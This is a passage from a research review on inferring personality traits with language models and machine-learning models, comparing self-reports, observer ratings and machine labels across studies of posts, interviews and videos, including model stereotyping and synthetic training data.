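Later studies have tried newer models and other kinds of text, with mixed results. According to 360info, a study of ChatGPT-4 used more than 2,400 student essays and posts from nearly 300 X users. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that the study's correlations were about 0.25 to 0.40 and that the model's stated confidence poorly predicted its accuracy.

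Language models have been less accurate at inferring personality from interviews. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini and versions of Llama and DeepSeek on interviews with 518 adults who had answered the BFI-10. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. Asking the models to reason step by step did not make them more accurate.

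A year later, the same group used these interviews again in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 mini also did poorly when simply asked for scores. But after training on the self-reports of 80% of the participants, GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on the other 20%, in the better of two runs. Those figures are far above the 0.42 to 0.48 that Novikov and colleagues considered a credible upper limit.

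The interviews come from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured adults, students and community members, which asked different questions. A trained model can easily distinguish a firefighter from a student, so if the groups' average scores differ, it can predict part of the label by recognizing the group rather than assessing personality. Participants' self-reports averaged 2.74 for conscientiousness and 2.63 for agreeableness, below the midpoint, whereas people normally rate themselves above it on both. A scoring difference between the five studies could explain both the low averages and the high correlations, but so could real differences between the groups.

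*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for models not trained for the task. Seven commercial models scored people's spoken streams of thought and daily video diaries. Their scores matched self-reports at least as well as other people's ratings typically do, and the average of all seven matched best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the personality self-reports being accurate.

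The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. According to the same announcement, the study did not test the models against friends or family, so the comparison must rest on figures from other research. The study also had only a little over 160 participants. Even so, diaries and streams of thought plausibly contain more private material than Facebook posts, which would help any rater.

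### Why consistent scores can be wrong

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, measured the consistency and accuracy of the models' personality scores for the same people. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians, who had also completed the TIPI, and asked for every score ten times.

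| Trait | Gemini, repeated runs | Gemini and GPT-4o, same posts | Both models, one year's posts and the next | Both models and self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Neuroticism | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Openness | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The first column gives the intraclass correlation for a single run, and averaging ten runs raises it to 0.99 or more. The last column is corrected for TIPI's unreliability, and the uncorrected figures range from 0.13 to 0.23.

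The numbers fall from left to right because each comparison exposes another source of error. When Gemini scores the same posts again with the same instructions, only the randomness in how it picks its answer varies. A consistent error, such as always taking exclamation marks for extraversion, would appear in all ten runs. Comparison with a second model can reveal errors specific to Gemini, but both models were trained on large amounts of human writing and may have learned the same stereotypes. Comparison with a different year of posts shows how much a score depends on what someone happened to write about. Only the last comparison uses information from outside the posts, and even for openness, the scores share only about 10% of their variance with error-free self-reports.

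A reliability of 0.99 for machine labels therefore shows very little about their quality. In the interviews, GPT-4o mini's answers to whether a participant "is outgoing, sociable" had an intraclass correlation of 0.93 across three runs, yet ratings from all three models in the main test correlated negatively with participants' self-ratings on that item. The models may have shared a mistake, or someone may have reversed the item in the data, and repeated runs can't show which.

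Models can also rank people slightly better than chance and still get their trait scores badly wrong. Marengo and colleagues found that both models rated people much lower on conscientiousness than the people rated themselves. On TIPI's seven-point scale, the combined scores were off by an average of 2.01 points, compared with 2.05 for random guesses.

### Stereotypes that pass to the next model

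The Facebook study also gives an example of a shared bias. Women rated themselves as slightly more agreeable than men did, by about 0.15 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistics), but the gap in GPT-4's scores was about 0.89. GPT-4 also rated women as more extraverted, conscientious and open, although women's and men's self-reports did not differ significantly on those traits. Its neuroticism scores showed no gender difference, while the self-reports differed by 0.43.

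If a developer has GPT-4 score 100,000 people's posts for agreeableness and trains a smaller model on the scores, the smaller model will learn to treat writing typical of women as a sign of high agreeableness. It will exaggerate the gender gap about as much as GPT-4 did. As with First Impressions, testing the model on labels from the same source won't reveal the problem, and labelling another million people the same way won't remove it.

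A smaller model trained on a language model's labels may look better than one trained on human ratings simply because the machine labels are more predictable. When five people rated each YouTube vlogger, their average agreeableness rating had a reliability of 0.64, which limits a model's correlation with it to about 0.80. Averaged machine scores contain almost no random error, so their limit is close to 1.

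Peters and Matz standardised the scores separately for men and women, which removes the gap between the two groups' averages, and the correlations with self-reports barely changed. But this method also removes real differences between men and women, and it requires researchers to know each person's gender and to have identified the stereotype first.

### Machine drafts that people check

*Perception or Prejudice?*, the 2026 benchmark built on ChaLearn clips, describes how people corrected a model's observations of 1,104 videos. The model first listed small observable events, such as a raised eyebrow or a pause, without interpreting them. Twenty-four trained annotators then checked 45,609 of these clues against the videos. They accepted 78.2%, corrected 14.6% and deleted 5.9% as nonexistent. The organisers discarded work by annotators who accepted suspiciously many clues, and the remaining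 annotators corrected or deleted 23%.

Annotators therefore had to fix or remove roughly one clue in five, which is a good reason to check such drafts before using them. The checks weren't especially reliable, though. Two annotators judging the same video gave the same verdict 77% of the time, but they would agree about 64% of the time by chance because both accept most clues, so kappa is only about 0.37. Annotators also added only 605 clues that the model had missed, about 1% of the number it drafted. People who start from a draft may correct the listed clues without looking hard for missing ones.

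A second model then received each trait level, taken from the original ChaLearn scores, and wrote an explanation for it that cited the verified clues. The explanations are therefore plausible justifications for ratings that online workers had already made, and the workers may have based their ratings on something else.

The benchmark tests whether multimodal models, which process video or images as well as text, can base their judgements on visible evidence. A model rates the five traits on a five-level scale, explains its ratings, and answers multiple-choice questions about the clues, such as when an expression changes. Among videos on which the model got at least three of the five ratings right, the "prejudice rate" is the share on which it answered fewer than half of the clue questions correctly.

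| Model | Ratings exactly right | Prejudice rate | Videos with good ratings, explanation and clue answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 17% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 11% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 70% | 5% |
| Mean of all 27 models | 50% | 51% | 10% |
| Always answering "medium" | 48% | – | – |

The 51% figure is an average over models of very different ages and sizes. The rate was 16% for GPT-5.5 and 70% for GPT-4o, although their ratings were almost equally accurate. Newer models have become better at finding the evidence, but the three best open models still averaged 47%.

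It is less clear that the other ratings were prejudiced. A model might rate someone as extraverted because of an obvious smile and still fail a question about where in the frame a hand moved at 12.6 seconds. Models averaged 31% accuracy on questions about locating body parts, the hardest type, and 65% on questions about cause and effect. If rating ability and clue-finding were unrelated, the prejudice rate would equal the share of videos on which the model did badly on the questions. To show that a rating depends on a clue, researchers would have to remove the clue from the video and see whether the rating changes.

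The ratings deserve more suspicion than they get. The benchmark compares them with random guessing, which is right 20% of the time. But 47.5% of the correct answers are "medium", so a program that always answers "medium" would be right 47.5% of the time. Eight of the 27 models did worse than that.

### Text written to order

The labels in the datasets above describe real people. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead generated the 100,000 short dialogues in *BIG5-CHAT*, in which one speaker has a high or low level of a chosen trait. They took 10,000 everyday scenarios from an earlier collection written by GPT-3.5 and produced ten replies to each, one for the high and one for the low level of each Big Five trait.

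Two models wrote each reply together. The base model was an ordinary language model, and the "expert" was a model that the team had trained on 846,304 Facebook posts with personality scores. Before each new word, both models scored every possible next word, and the program added the scores:

combined score = base score + γ × expert score

The setting γ determines the expert's influence. If γ is 1, the base model scores "party" and "library" equally, and the expert for high extraversion scores "party" one point higher than "library", then "party" becomes about 2.7 times as likely as "library".

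The resulting label records what the researchers told the program to write, and there is no speaker whose extraversion anyone could measure. To check whether their method produces text that expresses the intended trait, Li's team trained a classifier on the Facebook posts and applied it to 1,000 newly generated posts. Its predictions matched the intended level in 80% of cases, compared with 59% when GPT-4o mini wrote the posts from a simple instruction. If the dialogues are no better than the posts, the classifier's predictions would differ from the labels for about a fifth of them.

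The classifier's accuracy also raises doubts about the Facebook scores. It identified the high or low label of real posts 93.8% of the time, which is too accurate for labels based on questionnaires. Even predictions made from every author's true score would match a high-low split of questionnaire scores with a reliability of 0.90 only about 90% of the time, and one Facebook post provides far less information. The most likely explanation is that another program had calculated the scores from the text. *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes that procedure for its own training posts, and Vu also led the team behind the Facebook collection. Li and colleagues present their dialogues as grounded in human data, and the words probably are, but their link to anyone's questionnaire is indirect.

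PsychAdapter generates text for any combination of trait scores. Two psychologists sorted sets of its sentences into low, neutral and high with 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The low and high sets were generated for scores three standard deviations from the mean, and only about one person in 740 scores that high on a normally distributed trait. At that setting, the text for high extraversion includes "the night is young and the party is just beginning", and the text for low extraversion includes "the computer is back up and running". The psychologists' accuracy shows that the text fits their idea of each trait, but real introverts may write quite differently.

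*Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (Wang, Zou and Jiang, 2025) applies a more demanding test to simulated people, checking whether their answers have the structure and variety of human questionnaire data and whether the answers predict behaviour. Synthetic text without such checks is best kept for its original purpose, which in BIG5-CHAT was to give chatbots a personality, because a recogniser trained on it would learn how language models portray extraverts rather than how extraverts write.

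### When machine labels are worth using

Some studies are possible only because machine labels require so little human work. The observers of the Japanese videos each answered about 29,000 questions, whereas a model can complete a 120-item questionnaire about every person in a large collection without fatigue. It can also process two years of someone's posts, which few human raters would read carefully. If researchers publish their instructions and the model version, others can repeat the scoring, at least for as long as the company keeps that version available.

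*LLMs Personality* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted personality from video interviews with 685 people about as well as a purpose-built model, or better. Training models for the task still helps when suitable labels exist. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments*, a study of written answers, found that predictions agreed more with self-reports the more closely researchers adapted their models to the task, and that language models without this training did worst.

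Language-model labels are most defensible when combined with questionnaire labels. Researchers who want machine scores for 50,000 people can give a few hundred of them a good questionnaire and compare the two sets of scores. With 400 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.39, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful label from a nearly worthless one. Researchers could also use this sample to detect a gender gap as large as GPT-4's.

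## How far self-reports and observer ratings agree

Friends' ratings are commonly used to evaluate a language model's personality scores, but in Peters and Matz's sample, friends' ratings and self-reports correlated at only about 0.30. Random error can't explain a correlation that low. Two reliable labels of the same trait can still differ if each source has its own consistent bias.

Self-reports and observer ratings can both have a reliability of 1 and still correlate at only 0.50. This would happen if a self-report were the sum of the trait and a lasting bias in how people see themselves, and an observer rating were the sum of the trait and a bias that all the observers share. The trait and the two biases would have to be uncorrelated and have equal variances, with no random error in either label.

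### What observers need to see

The psychologist David Funder proposed the Realistic Accuracy Model in 1995 to explain how people judge one another correctly. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) lists its four conditions as relevance, availability, detection and utilisation, all of which must be met for people to judge someone without guessing. Suppose the woman with the holiday video is very conscientious. She must do something that reflects this, such as planning the trip in detail (relevance), and the video must include some sign of it, such as a remark about her spreadsheet of train times (availability). The strangers must notice the remark (detection) and interpret it as conscientiousness rather than nerves about travelling (utilisation).

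The model implies that a visible trait such as extraversion is easier to judge than emotional stability or openness, which consist more of feelings and thoughts. Funder also expected observers to have trouble with evaluative traits (those that bring praise or blame), most clearly agreeableness, because people hide behaviour that would count against them.

Strangers are especially poor judges of neuroticism. *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance* suggests that this is because the usual settings, such as a calm chat to a camera, give people little reason to show how they react to stress. If so, showing the same clip to more raters won't help.

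### What people know about themselves

Under Simine Vazire's self-other knowledge asymmetry model (*Who Knows What About a Person?*, 2010), people should judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, while others should judge them better on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence. Neither should have much of an advantage on extraversion, which is visible and only mildly evaluative.

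The blind spot exists because people have a lot at stake when they judge themselves. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire writes that this distorts self-perception in many directions, not only upwards. Vazire's article for the Association for Psychological Science reports that close friends and relatives often rated people's intelligence and looks higher than people rated their own, but still rated the smartest and most attractive people highest. Self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality, because some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves.

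Funder's and Vazire's predictions about evaluative traits are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Observers may judge a person's agreeableness less accurately than the person's extraversion, but still more accurately than the person does.

The evidence for Vazire's model is mixed. Abilities make a good test because researchers can compare ratings with test scores. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) tested 233 people aged 14 and 215 aged 18. Among the 14-year-olds, only classmates' ratings were valid for verbal intelligence, as the model predicts. But both self-ratings and peer ratings were valid for numerical intelligence, although it is surely just as evaluative.

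*Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a W. W. Norton textbook passage, describes a 1996 study by Kolar and co-authors in which close acquaintances predicted participants' behaviour better than the participants did in nearly every comparison. This included talkativeness, where acquaintances should have no advantage according to the model. According to the same passage, people know their own emotional experience best. Some of the support comes from studies in which self-ratings predicted daily logs of emotions better than other people's ratings did. Those studies favour self-ratings because the same person supplies both the rating and the log.

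### Agreement by trait and acquaintance

Connelly and Ones combined results from 263 samples totaling about 44,000 people. The first four columns of figures below give the average correlation between a self-report and one observer's rating. The last column gives the estimated correlation if self-reports were perfectly stable and the observer rating were the average of an unlimited number of strangers' ratings.

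| Trait | Family | Friends | Work colleagues | Strangers | Strangers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Emotional stability | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The last column matters most for datasets of short clips. Even with an unlimited number of raters, strangers' impressions of extraversion would share less than a fifth of their variance with self-reports, and their impressions of emotional stability only about a twentieth.

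Strangers also agree with one another much more than with the person they are judging. Two strangers' ratings correlated at 0.40 for extraversion and 0.23 for emotional stability, compared with 0.22 and 0.08 between one stranger's rating and the self-report. Watching the same footage or holding the same stereotypes can raise agreement among strangers without making their ratings accurate.

Closeness raises agreement more than frequent contact does. Colleagues may see someone every day, but on most traits their ratings match self-reports little better than strangers' ratings do. Parents have usually known the person longest, but their ratings of extraversion correlated with self-reports at 0.36, compared with 0.50 for spouses. Connelly and Ones attribute the advantage of closeness mainly to better chances to see relevant behaviour. Spouses and close friends have also heard the person describe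 themselves for years, so part of their agreement may come from repeating that description.

Connelly and Ones found that disagreement between observers explains the low figures for agreeableness better than Funder's idea that people hide their unkind side. Across all types of observer, self-reports correlated with one observer's ratings at 0.39 for agreeableness and 0.51 for extraversion, after adjustment only for changes in each rater's answers over time. Correcting for disagreement between observers as well raised the correlations to 0.71 and 0.77. If people successfully hid their unkindness, observers as a group would lack the evidence too, and the gap would remain. Observers probably disagree about agreeableness because some like the person more than others do.

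These corrections deserve some caution. For openness, the corrected correlation between people's self-ratings and ratings by those they live with is 0.99, which would mean almost perfect agreement after removing random error. But this figure depends on an estimate of observer agreement from only three samples.

### Equal averages, different people

*Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* compared average self-reports with average ratings by other people in 152 samples with 33,033 people and found a mean difference of −0.038 standard deviations, which is practically zero. If people generally flattered themselves, their self-reports would have been more favourable than the other ratings. Moderate differences appeared only when the observers were strangers, which the paper interprets as people being critical of those they don't know.

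Equal averages don't imply agreement about individuals. If three people rate themselves 2, 3 and 4 and their friends rate them 4, 3 and 2, both averages are 3 and the correlation is −1. More realistically, suppose self-reports and friends' ratings have the same average, a standard deviation *s* of 0.8 points and a correlation *r* of 0.40. The differences between each person's two scores then have a standard deviation of

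*s*√(2(1 − *r*)) = 0.88

If the differences are normally distributed, self-reports and observer ratings differ by an average of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Swapping one set of labels for the other would not change the dataset's mean, but it would give many people a noticeably different label.

### AVI-Personality

The *AVI-Personality* dataset, released in August 2026, has both self-reports and observer ratings for the same people. *Assessing personality traits and interview performance from asynchronous video interviews* (2025) describes a 2025 competition that used data from an earlier version of the project. The team recruited 793 American adults online and kept 646, excluding the rest mostly because of damaged sound or incomplete answers. Each person applied for a fictitious management traineeship by recording answers to six questions, making 3,876 videos in all. They had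 one attempt at each question and were told to speak for one to two minutes.

All participants also completed the HEXACO-100, with alphas from 0.84 to 0.90. The paper describes the twelve raters as personality psychologists, and each had nine hours of training. At least three of them rated each participant on five-point scales that describe the behaviour expected at each level.

The design tests trait activation theory, which holds that people express a trait in their behaviour only when the situation gives them occasion to. This is close to Funder's condition of relevance. People answered two generic questions, one about their strengths and weaknesses and one about how their best friend would describe them. Four other questions each targeted a specific trait. The agreeableness question was about how they usually react when someone annoys them, and the conscientiousness question was about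 how typical it is of them to have a disorganised workspace.

| Trait | Reliability, generic questions | Reliability, targeted questions | Correlation with self-report, targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Agreeableness | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Honesty-humility | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Openness | 0.72 | – | – |
| Emotionality | 0.63 | – | – |

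The reliabilities are for absolute agreement, which is the better measure here because different participants had different raters. The paper puts more weight on consistency, which is higher, at 0.79 to 0.88 for the targeted questions.

Targeted questions made the ratings more reliable for all four traits and, for most traits, closer to the self-reports. For extraversion, the correlation with self-reports rose only from 0.38 to 0.42, which could be chance. The raters watched four targeted answers but only two generic ones, so some of the improvement may come from having more to watch.

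Random error explains little of the remaining disagreement. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between self-reports and observer ratings from 0.42 to about 0.49 for extraversion, and from 0.22 to about 0.30 for honesty-humility. For conscientiousness, it rises to roughly 0.5, well above the 0.34 that Connelly and Ones estimated for strangers in general.

That result supports trait activation, but questions such as "How do you usually behave when you enter a new team?" may also have raised agreement by getting people to describe themselves. Someone who considers themselves outgoing will say so to the camera and again on the questionnaire, and a rater who simply believes them will agree with the self-report. The observer ratings then partly repeat the self-report. Questions about one specific event, with no invitation to generalise, would provide a stricter test.

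Self-reports and observer ratings can also agree because observers know the person's gender. Emotionality ratings from the generic questions correlated with self-reports at 0.37, the second-highest figure for those questions. Gender accounted for about 13% of the variance in self-reported emotionality and 18% in the observers' ratings. If the difference between men and women runs in the same direction in both, gender alone would produce a correlation of about √(0.13 × 0.18), or 0.15. Raters who use gender as a clue may be right about the average man and woman, but gender doesn't help them distinguish between people of the same gender.

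### Do observer ratings predict recruiters' judgements better?

Five professional recruiters also watched all six answers and scored each candidate on four competencies, such as integrity, and on overall interview performance. The psychologists' trait ratings explained 18% to 27% of the variance in the recruiters' scores, while the self-reports explained 3% to 11%. *AVI-Personality* presents this as evidence that the psychologists' ratings are valid.

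The comparison is unfair to the self-reports because the psychologists and the recruiters watched the same videos. A candidate who had slept badly or had a poor microphone could make a weak impression on both groups, but this would not show up in the questionnaire. Suppose half the variance in the psychologists' ratings comes from the trait and half from the impression the recording made. If the recruiters' scores correlate at 0.50 with that impression and not at all with the trait, the psychologists' ratings will still explain 12.5% of the variance in the recruiters' scores.

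Several results suggest that something like this happened. Ratings from the targeted questions were more reliable and mostly agreed better with self-reports, but they predicted the recruiters' scores no better than ratings from the generic questions. The generic set covered two more traits, which may have made up for its lower reliability. Education accounted for about 5% of the variance in conscientiousness ratings from the generic questions and 4% in recruiters' overall scores, but almost none in self-reported conscientiousness. The raters and recruiters may both have responded to a polished way of speaking.

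Connelly and Ones examined how well ratings by friends and acquaintances predict the impressions people make on strangers. These ratings predicted the impressions about as well as self-reports did. For extraversion, the correlations were 0.31 for acquaintances and 0.33 for self-reports, and for conscientiousness they were 0.25 and 0.24. The strangers judged traits rather than suitability for a job, and the data cover only about 1,000 people, but the result suggests that much of the observers' advantage in *AVI-Personality* comes from the shared footage.

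Observer ratings do seem to predict performance at work, as opposed to in an interview, better than self-reports do. Connelly and Ones excluded studies in which the same supervisor rated both personality and performance. In the remaining studies, one observer's rating of conscientiousness correlated with job performance at 0.29, compared with 0.20 for self-reports. Most of these observers were colleagues, who had seen the person at work, but *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* found an advantage even for acquaintances who knew the person only outside work. That study had only 97 targets, and people who have known someone for years differ from raters who have seen a few minutes of video. Researchers would need to follow people into real jobs to find out whether the *AVI-Personality* ratings share this advantage.

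### Simulated interviews with young adults

*Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) used a similar method with students aged 18 to 23. Fifty-five students answered work-related questions, 33 answered broader personal ones, and 30 of them did both. Four trained observers rated all the videos. Tianyi Zhang is also the first author of *AVI-Personality*.

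The reliability of the averaged ratings of the students' personalities ranged from 0.27 to 0.65 across both interviews, well below the values in *AVI-Personality*. One likely reason is that students of similar age differ less from one another than American adults in general do.

In the work-related interview, self-reports and observer ratings correlated at 0.41 for extraversion and 0.33 for agreeableness. The extraversion correlation is almost the same as in *AVI-Personality*, but with 55 people its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.61. None of the other four correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, nor was any correlation in the broader interview. A study this small would miss most correlations of the size usually found between self-reports and strangers' ratings.

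The study is more informative about the effect of having the same observers make every rating. The observers who rated the students' personality also rated their competence. Their ratings of agreeableness correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of how supportive and cooperative the student seemed. The agreeableness ratings had a reliability of 0.65, and no competence rating in that interview had a reliability above 0.64. If the errors in the two ratings were independent, the expected correlation would be at most √(0.65 × 0.64), or about 0.65. The errors must therefore be correlated, unless the reliability estimates are far too low. Zhang and Chang warn of this halo effect, in which a general liking for someone raises all their scores, and recommend separate teams of raters.

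Self-reports can also change between sessions. The 30 students who did both interviews filled in the HEXACO-100 after each one, and their average agreeableness score was 0.23 points lower after the broader interview. The questions in that interview may have reminded them of different behaviour.

### Which label is right?

A low correlation between two labels doesn't show which one is wrong, and a high correlation makes both more credible only if they don't share a source of error. In *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, Funder recommends gathering all the information relevant to a judgement and then deciding as well as possible, while accepting that the answer will remain uncertain. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* takes the same approach and lists three kinds of evidence: agreement with the person, agreement between observers, and successful prediction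 of behaviour.

With a third measure, researchers can estimate how closely each label follows the trait. If self-reports (*S*), observer ratings (*O*) and a measure of behaviour (*B*) have nothing in common except the trait, then

correlation of *S* with the trait = √(*r*ₛₒ × *r*ₛ₈ / *r*ₒ₈)

where *r*ₛₒ is the correlation between self-reports and observer ratings, and *r*ₛ₈ and *r*ₒ₈ are their correlations with behaviour. Exchanging *S* and *O* gives the figure for observers. If *r*ₛₒ is 0.40 and the other two correlations are both 0.20, each label correlates with the trait at 0.63, and neither is better.

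Now suppose the third measure is a recruiter's score based on the same video, and the shared footage raises *r*ₒ₈ to 0.40. The formula then gives 0.89 for observers and 0.45 for self-reports, although neither label has changed. A daily log written by the person would instead raise the figure for self-reports and lower the one for observers.

Records of everyday behaviour come closer to a neutral measure. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl tested self-ratings and other people's ratings against daily behaviour. However, such records capture visible traits best and reveal little about how anxious someone feels while behaving normally.

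When no neutral measure exists, researchers can combine self-reports and observer ratings. The study of strangers' judgements of neuroticism measured accuracy against an average of self-reports and ratings by people who knew the participants. Averaging reduces the bias of each source, but it is a poor choice for a developer who wants to predict how people describe themselves, which calls for self-reports, or what impression they make, which calls for observer ratings.

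## What models learn from each kind of label

Researchers can measure how much the choice of label matters by training one model on self-reports and another on observer ratings of the same recordings, keeping everything else the same. Mairesse, Walker and colleagues (2007) were among the first to try this, in *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality*. They used recordings of 96 people's everyday speech, for which both the speakers and observers had answered a Big Five questionnaire. According to *Comparing approaches for mitigating intergroup variability in personality recognition* (2018), the models predicted the observers' ratings well but predicted self-reports no better than a baseline guess.

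The failure with self-reports probably applies only to the speech recordings, because the same team's essay classifiers, which also used self-reports, did somewhat better than guessing. Even for speech, the failure is only weak evidence that recordings reveal nothing about how people describe themselves. With 96 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.20, so the team could easily have missed a weak relationship.

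### Two sets of models from the same mock interviews

Hickman and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using mock job interviews with 1,073 people in three samples. Online workers talked about either a personal topic or their dream job and a disappointment. One group of students answered three general questions, such as one about a time they had shown leadership. Another group answered five questions, each meant to bring out one Big Five trait. The recordings averaged about three minutes for the online workers and seven for the students. Most participants also completed a questionnaire of 50 or 60 items, and at least three trained raters watched each recording and scored the person with the TIPI.

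Software converted each recording into numbers that described what people said, how they sounded, and how their faces and heads moved. The team then trained 30 models, one for each combination of five traits, three samples and two kinds of label. Each model predicts a trait as a weighted sum of these cues. The method, elastic net regression, chooses the weights that minimise

squared error + λ × [α × sum of |weights| + (1 − α)/2 × sum of weights²]

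The second term penalises large weights. The parameter λ controls the penalty's strength, and α controls how readily the penalty removes a cue by setting its weight to zero. Without a penalty, a model with more cues than there are people in the training data could match the training labels perfectly by chance.

The team tested the models with nested cross-validation. They split each sample into ten parts and set one aside. They tried ten values of each setting using only the other nine parts and kept the best combination. They then trained a model on those nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and repeated the process until every part had served as the test set. This prevents researchers from choosing settings that happen to suit the test data. Novikov and colleagues found that only 44 of the 218 modelling studies they reviewed explicitly separated training, tuning and testing.

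The last two columns below give the average correlation between the models' predictions and the labels they were trained to predict.

| Sample | People with ratings | People with self-reports | Models trained on self-reports | Models trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 324 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Students, general questions | 432 | 382 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Students, trait questions | 317 | 289 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
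| Average | – | – | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Noisy questionnaires can't explain the difference. The self-reports had an average alpha of 0.85 and the ratings an average ICC of 0.67, so correcting for attenuation widens the gap, to 0.13 for self-reports and 0.49 for ratings. The self-report models were trained on fewer people, especially among the online workers. But in the last sample the numbers of people were almost equal, and the models trained on ratings still had twice the correlation.

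The advantage of training on ratings varied by trait. Models trained on ratings reached 0.65 for extraversion but only 0.27 for emotional stability. The self-report models reached 0.21 for emotional stability, which was not a statistically significant difference. This fits the theory that observers have little evidence when they judge private feelings.

The models trained on self-reports also barely distinguished one trait from another. On average, their predictions correlated at 0.12 with self-reports of the same trait and 0.08 with self-reports of the other traits. For the models trained on ratings, the averages were 0.40 and 0.20.

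More data can improve self-report models considerably. Hickman and colleagues cite Park and co-authors' language models, which were trained on nearly 70,000 Facebook users and had an average correlation of 0.38 with self-reports. The interview models reached about the same correlation with strangers' ratings using only a few hundred people. The comparison is rough, since years of Facebook posts contain different information from a few minutes of video, but it suggests that strangers' impressions are much easier to learn than self-reports.

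The human raters agreed with the self-reports better than the self-report models did, with an average correlation of 0.21 compared with 0.12, although the raters had never seen anyone's answers. According to *Twenty Years of Personality Computing*, Hinds and Joinson's meta-analysis likewise found that human judges agreed with self-reports more closely than computer predictions did. A model trained on 170 questionnaires must learn what a loud voice might mean from those alone, without a human rater's lifetime of experience with other people.

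### Other interviews, pictures and videos

*Beyond traditional interviews* (2024) reports a smaller gap. Its 710 participants answered eight questions about extraversion and conscientiousness in a mock interview. Models explained an average of 32% of the variance in observers' ratings and 12% in self-reports, equivalent to correlations of about 0.57 and 0.35.

The self-report result is much better than the 0.12 from the earlier interviews, perhaps partly because of the questions. The models explained more variance when people answered questions relevant to the trait. In Hickman and colleagues' study, too, the self-report models did best with the students who got trait-specific questions. When people answer questions about their habits, they give a model some of the same information they put in the questionnaire.

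The gap also appears when the input is a collection of pictures. PsychoFlickr contains 200 favourite images for each of 300 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr, with labels from the users themselves and from strangers. Novikov and colleagues converted the results of one study of this dataset into approximate correlations:

| Trait | Self-reports | Strangers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.25 | 0.54 |
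| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Extraversion | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Agreeableness | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The result for neuroticism is surprising because the trait is usually among the hardest to judge from a recording. Strangers apparently make fairly predictable guesses about how anxious someone is from the pictures that person likes, but the self-reports show that such guesses aren't necessarily very accurate.

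Liao and colleagues trained the same neural networks on strangers' ratings from First Impressions and on self-reports from UDIVA, the collection of filmed conversations and games. The best average concordance correlation (CCC) was 0.63 for ratings and 0.18 for self-reports. This comparison is weaker evidence about labels than the others, because First Impressions has thousands of speakers and UDIVA has 147. The overlap between training and test videos in First Impressions may also have raised its score.

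The network with the best result on First Impressions had a CCC of almost zero on UDIVA, but it also had the lowest average squared error of all the networks tested there. Its error was 0.957, compared with 1.282 for the network with the highest CCC. This is another case of near-constant guesses producing a low error. None of the networks predicted self-reports well.

In speech studies, raters who hear a recording get different information from raters who read the transcript. *Analysis and Modeling of Self-Reported and Observer-Reported Personality Scores* (2024) compares strangers' judgements of recordings of spontaneous speech with judgements of the transcripts. The speakers had already answered a personality questionnaire, and the paper models both their self-reports and the strangers' ratings from the speakers' words and voices. If a model is trained to predict ratings of the recordings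 from transcripts alone, it lacks the tone of voice that the raters heard, which could make the ratings look harder to learn than they are.

### Observers and models use the same cues

The clearest reason observers' ratings are easier to predict is that they correlate more strongly with word choice than self-reports do. Many studies measure word choice with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts how often a text uses words from categories such as negative emotion. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combined results for 52 LIWC categories from 31 samples with 85,724 people. On average, the categories explained 5.1% of the variance in self-reported traits and 38.5% in observers' ratings, equivalent to correlations of about 0.23 and 0.62.

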